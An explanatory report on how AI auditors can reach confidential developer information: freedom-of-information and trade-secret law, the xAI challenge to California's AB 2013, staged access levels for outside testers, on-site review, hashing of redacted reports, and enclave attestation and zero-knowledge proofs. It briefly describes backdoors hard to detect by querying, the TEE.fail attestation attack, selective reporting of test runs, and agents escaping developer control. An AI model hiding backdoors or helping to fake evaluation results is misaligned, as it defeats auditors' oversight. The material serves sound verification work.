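The EU deals with confidentiality mostly after the regulator has received the documents. Under the AI Act, developers have no general right to withhold technical documentation from the AI Office on the grounds that it contains trade secrets. Article 78 requires the authorities, and others who help apply the Act, to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. The authorities may request only information that is strictly necessary, must protect it against theft, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share it with regulators outside the EU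 that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Journalists and researchers can sometimes obtain a regulator's documents under freedom-of-information law, but California's SB 53 exempts the ones an auditor would most want from the state's Public Records Act: incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report containing anonymised and combined details of incidents. The law covers so few large developers that readers may guess which company had an incident, but such guesses would be weak evidence for an audit.

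The federal Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. Many courts used to ask whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected that test. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

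This exemption generally doesn't cover information that the agency produced itself. CAISI's own test results may therefore be easier to obtain than the documents a developer supplied with the model. The agency could still withhold them if they would reveal the developer's information or if another exemption applied, such as the one for classified material.

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents from the Commission, including its AI Office. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in release. It must still release any parts of a document that the exception does not cover. In 2020, the EU's highest court let the European Medicines Agency release drug trial reports because the manufacturers had not shown how releasing specific passages would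 harm them. Someone requesting a Model Report could make the same argument, but the AI Office could answer that releasing the report would help attackers. No court appears to have decided such a case.

A lawsuit may reveal more than a records request. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, made public how often the company had lost control of its agents.

### The right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

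California's redaction rule lets the company decide first what to keep secret. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected that approach for explanations of automated decisions (case C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer known as CK after Dun & Bradstreet Austria ran an automated credit check on her. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. CK had particular reason to want an explanation because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court confirmed the data protection authority's view that Dun & Bradstreet owed her more information, but the company supplied nothing further. Another court, in Vienna, then asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) how detailed the explanation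 had to be and how to weigh it against trade secrets, according to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025).

Credit agencies have a reasonable argument for secrecy. An agency's formula is a large part of what it sells, and customers who receive it have no duty to keep it confidential, so a competitor could obtain it by applying for a phone. People who knew the formula could also adjust their applications to get a better score. But CK could not challenge a mistake without seeing it, and the right to an explanation would be worth very little if a company could refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret.

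The court required the company to explain the procedure and principles behind the decision but did not require it to disclose the algorithm, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company might, for example, explain how far the result would have changed with different personal data. If it believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. Lawyers Week's *CJEU, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that a country may not make a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

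The ruling helps people subject to automated decisions, but it gives nobody a right to audit a model or read an unredacted risk report. The same procedure would still work well for disputed redactions in AI safety documents, because someone other than the developer would read the redacted passage before deciding whether it should stay secret. That reader would need enough technical knowledge to tell a real danger from an exaggerated one. Mondaq already expects the ruling to add to the authorities' workload.

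### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. A summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be given as a range), any copyrighted or personal information, and how the developer cleaned the data. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no procedure for marking information as confidential.

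xAI sued three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. The right to exclude others is the core of that property, xAI argued, so forced publication would destroy it completely. Competitors that learned which sources xAI used could acquire the same data, and xAI would lose its advantage.

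xAI's claim faces a difficulty because it depends partly on what the company could reasonably expect when it developed the information (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). xAI had released Grok-1 and Grok-2 by the time the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, but it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it knew the law was coming. Its argument is therefore probably strongest for its oldest models, whose training data is likely to interest competitors least.

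On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Courts often accept such details under seal, so xAI may still be able to supply them.

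xAI's second argument was that the state cannot force it to speak. Under the First Amendment, the outcome may depend on how strictly the court examines the law. Strict scrutiny, which xAI wanted, requires a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws survive it. Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, the state must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures. PPC Land mistakenly describes *Zauderer* as stricter than the intermediate test.

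Judge Bernal applied the intermediate test because the summaries help people choose between products. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his example of a customer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. But he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law requires too much.

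xAI argues that consumers learn more from test results, such as those in its model cards, than from lists of datasets. This is probably true of most consumers, but an auditor needs both. A high score means much less if the model trained on the test questions, which Anthropic had to clarify when it corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.5.

Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic published AB 2013 summaries without apparent difficulty, which weakens the claim that compliance gives away secrets. However, both summaries appear general, especially OpenAI's. If that level of detail satisfies the law, complying does xAI little harm but also gives auditors little to work with. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that a summary might give an illustrator a source and a collection period to check, but that the law does not expressly require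 a searchable list of works.

xAI appealed, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November, so Judge Bernal's order was still the latest ruling.

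Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad appeal ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could reach beyond training data and threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. California wants the most lenient test, because even the intermediate one would give companies a stronger basis for lawsuits. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the institute's brief supporting a relaxed standard for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

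SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to the property argument because developers can redact trade secrets, but it may be more vulnerable to the speech argument. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on their content-moderation policies. A company's account of how it judges catastrophic risk involves more opinion than a list of datasets does, so a court might treat it more like those reports.

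### Staged access for outside testers

A developer can let an auditor check information without publishing it. Under staged access, the developer releases more of a model, or more information about it, in steps and under confidentiality terms. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things that a developer can limit: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, which describe what a tester receives. (The AI Assurance Levels describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.)

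| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries to versions with and without safety training; the model's raw reasoning; classifiers on or off | System prompt; topics in the training data; safeguards and how well they perform; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Also extra training, the probability of each output token, and classifier responses | Also test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
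| AL3, white-box | Also the model's full internal state and the classifiers themselves | Also a breakdown of the training data, full test reports, transcripts and blocking thresholds | More than 20 business days |

A developer that limits access also limits what its testers can find, because deeper access can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester with black-box access needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the probability of each token can calculate the answer's likelihood from a single pass through the model by multiplying those probabilities. This works only for exact wording that the tester already has in mind.

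The same probabilities can reveal parts of the model's architecture, so AL2 carries more commercial risk. AL3 is riskier still, because a tester might reconstruct some of the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues recommend using temporary accounts, limiting access to what the task requires, and recording everything the tester does. Developers can also let testers use internal tools through an API while the weights stay on the company's servers.

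Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access cannot always replace another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, may be very hard to find through queries even if the tester has the whole training dataset. Extra documents also help little if the tester has no time to read them.

Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice expects, and AL2 as "clearly within reach". But outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, so recent tests have been shorter than AL1 calls for. Charnock and colleagues cite several precedents for AL2. OpenAI has let outsiders train a model on their own data and see token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers details of their classifiers, including known vulnerabilities.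 These examples come from different projects, so they do not show that any tester has had full AL2 access. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that companies can probably control the risk of leaks, mainly because other industries manage similar risks. This is plausible for trade secrets, since a competitor that used a leaked secret could face a lawsuit. It is less reassuring for a method of bypassing a biological weapons safeguard, because one leak could endanger the public in a way that a lawsuit could not undo.

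With staged access, a tester can establish how the supplied model behaved under the agreed conditions, but still has to trust that customers use the same model and that the developer has not withheld important facts. Confidentiality terms may also limit what the tester can publish, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### On-site review

Some records are too sensitive to send to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing them to a few members of the audit team on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Developers can screen the visitors, escort them and ban outside devices.

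Outsiders have already reviewed frontier developers' records this way. In 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it over copyright agreed that the authors' representatives could inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access. METR and Redwood Research also did much of their work on the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's premises.

An on-site reviewer can confirm what a record contains and question the people who wrote it. But the developer usually chooses which records to show, and nobody else can check the reviewer's reading if the notes and copies must stay on site. The reviewer can reduce the developer's influence over the selection by getting a complete index of the records and choosing from it at random.

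Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then depend on the AI's accuracy, and METR and Redwood found errors when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts. An auditor should read at least a random sample of the originals.

### Comparing the public version with the full text

An independent reviewer can read the full version of a document and tell the public whether the redactions change its meaning. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewer can confirm that the public version fairly represents the full one, but the full one may still be wrong. Readers also have to trust the reviewer, so it helps if the reviewer publishes the number of redactions, the reason for each, and whether any weakened the argument.

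A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day of release. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long report from its hash. If a court or auditor obtained the full report years later, anyone with that copy could recalculate the hash and check whether the developer had altered the text since release.

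For a short passage, such as a single redacted percentage, the developer should add a long random string before calculating the hash. Otherwise an outsider could hash every likely figure until one matched. A hash can be used to check that the text is unchanged, but not that it is true. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted information but does not require them to publish a hash, and no frontier developer appears to have published one for a risk report.

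### Proving that a test ran on a particular model

Hashes are also useful when an auditor wants proof that a test ran on a particular model but the developer won't hand over the weights. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its owner is not supposed to be able to read:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run and score the test.
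3. The developer loads the weights into the enclave, and the auditor loads the test questions, both in encrypted form.
4. The enclave runs the test, and the chip signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the weights and the program.
5. The auditor checks the signature using the chip manufacturer's public key.

This signed statement is called an attestation. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train later models on the questions because it never sees them.

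Even with an attestation, the developer could run the test 20 times with different settings and publish only the best result, unless the auditor requires a log of every run. The hash identifies the model in the enclave, but customers may be using another. To check this, the auditor would need either attestations from the public service as well or a comparison of the service's answers with those from the enclave.

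The auditor also has to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract the keys that sign attestations. A developer that runs the test in its own data centre has that access, so the auditor should ask for hardware that an independent party controls.

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested secure enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of a frontier one. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

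A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check a model's answer without trusting the chip or seeing the weights. The developer produces a mathematical proof that a model with the published hash gave a particular answer to a particular question. These proofs are slow to produce. A 2024 method called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 10,000 test answers one after another would take about 104 days, and frontier models are much larger.

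An auditor could save most of that time by asking for proofs of only some of the answers. The developer would first publish a hash of all 10,000, so that it could not change them later, and the auditor would then choose 60 at random. If the developer had faked 5% of the answers, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^60). The 60 proofs would take 15 hours. No one appears to have published a proof of this kind for a frontier model.
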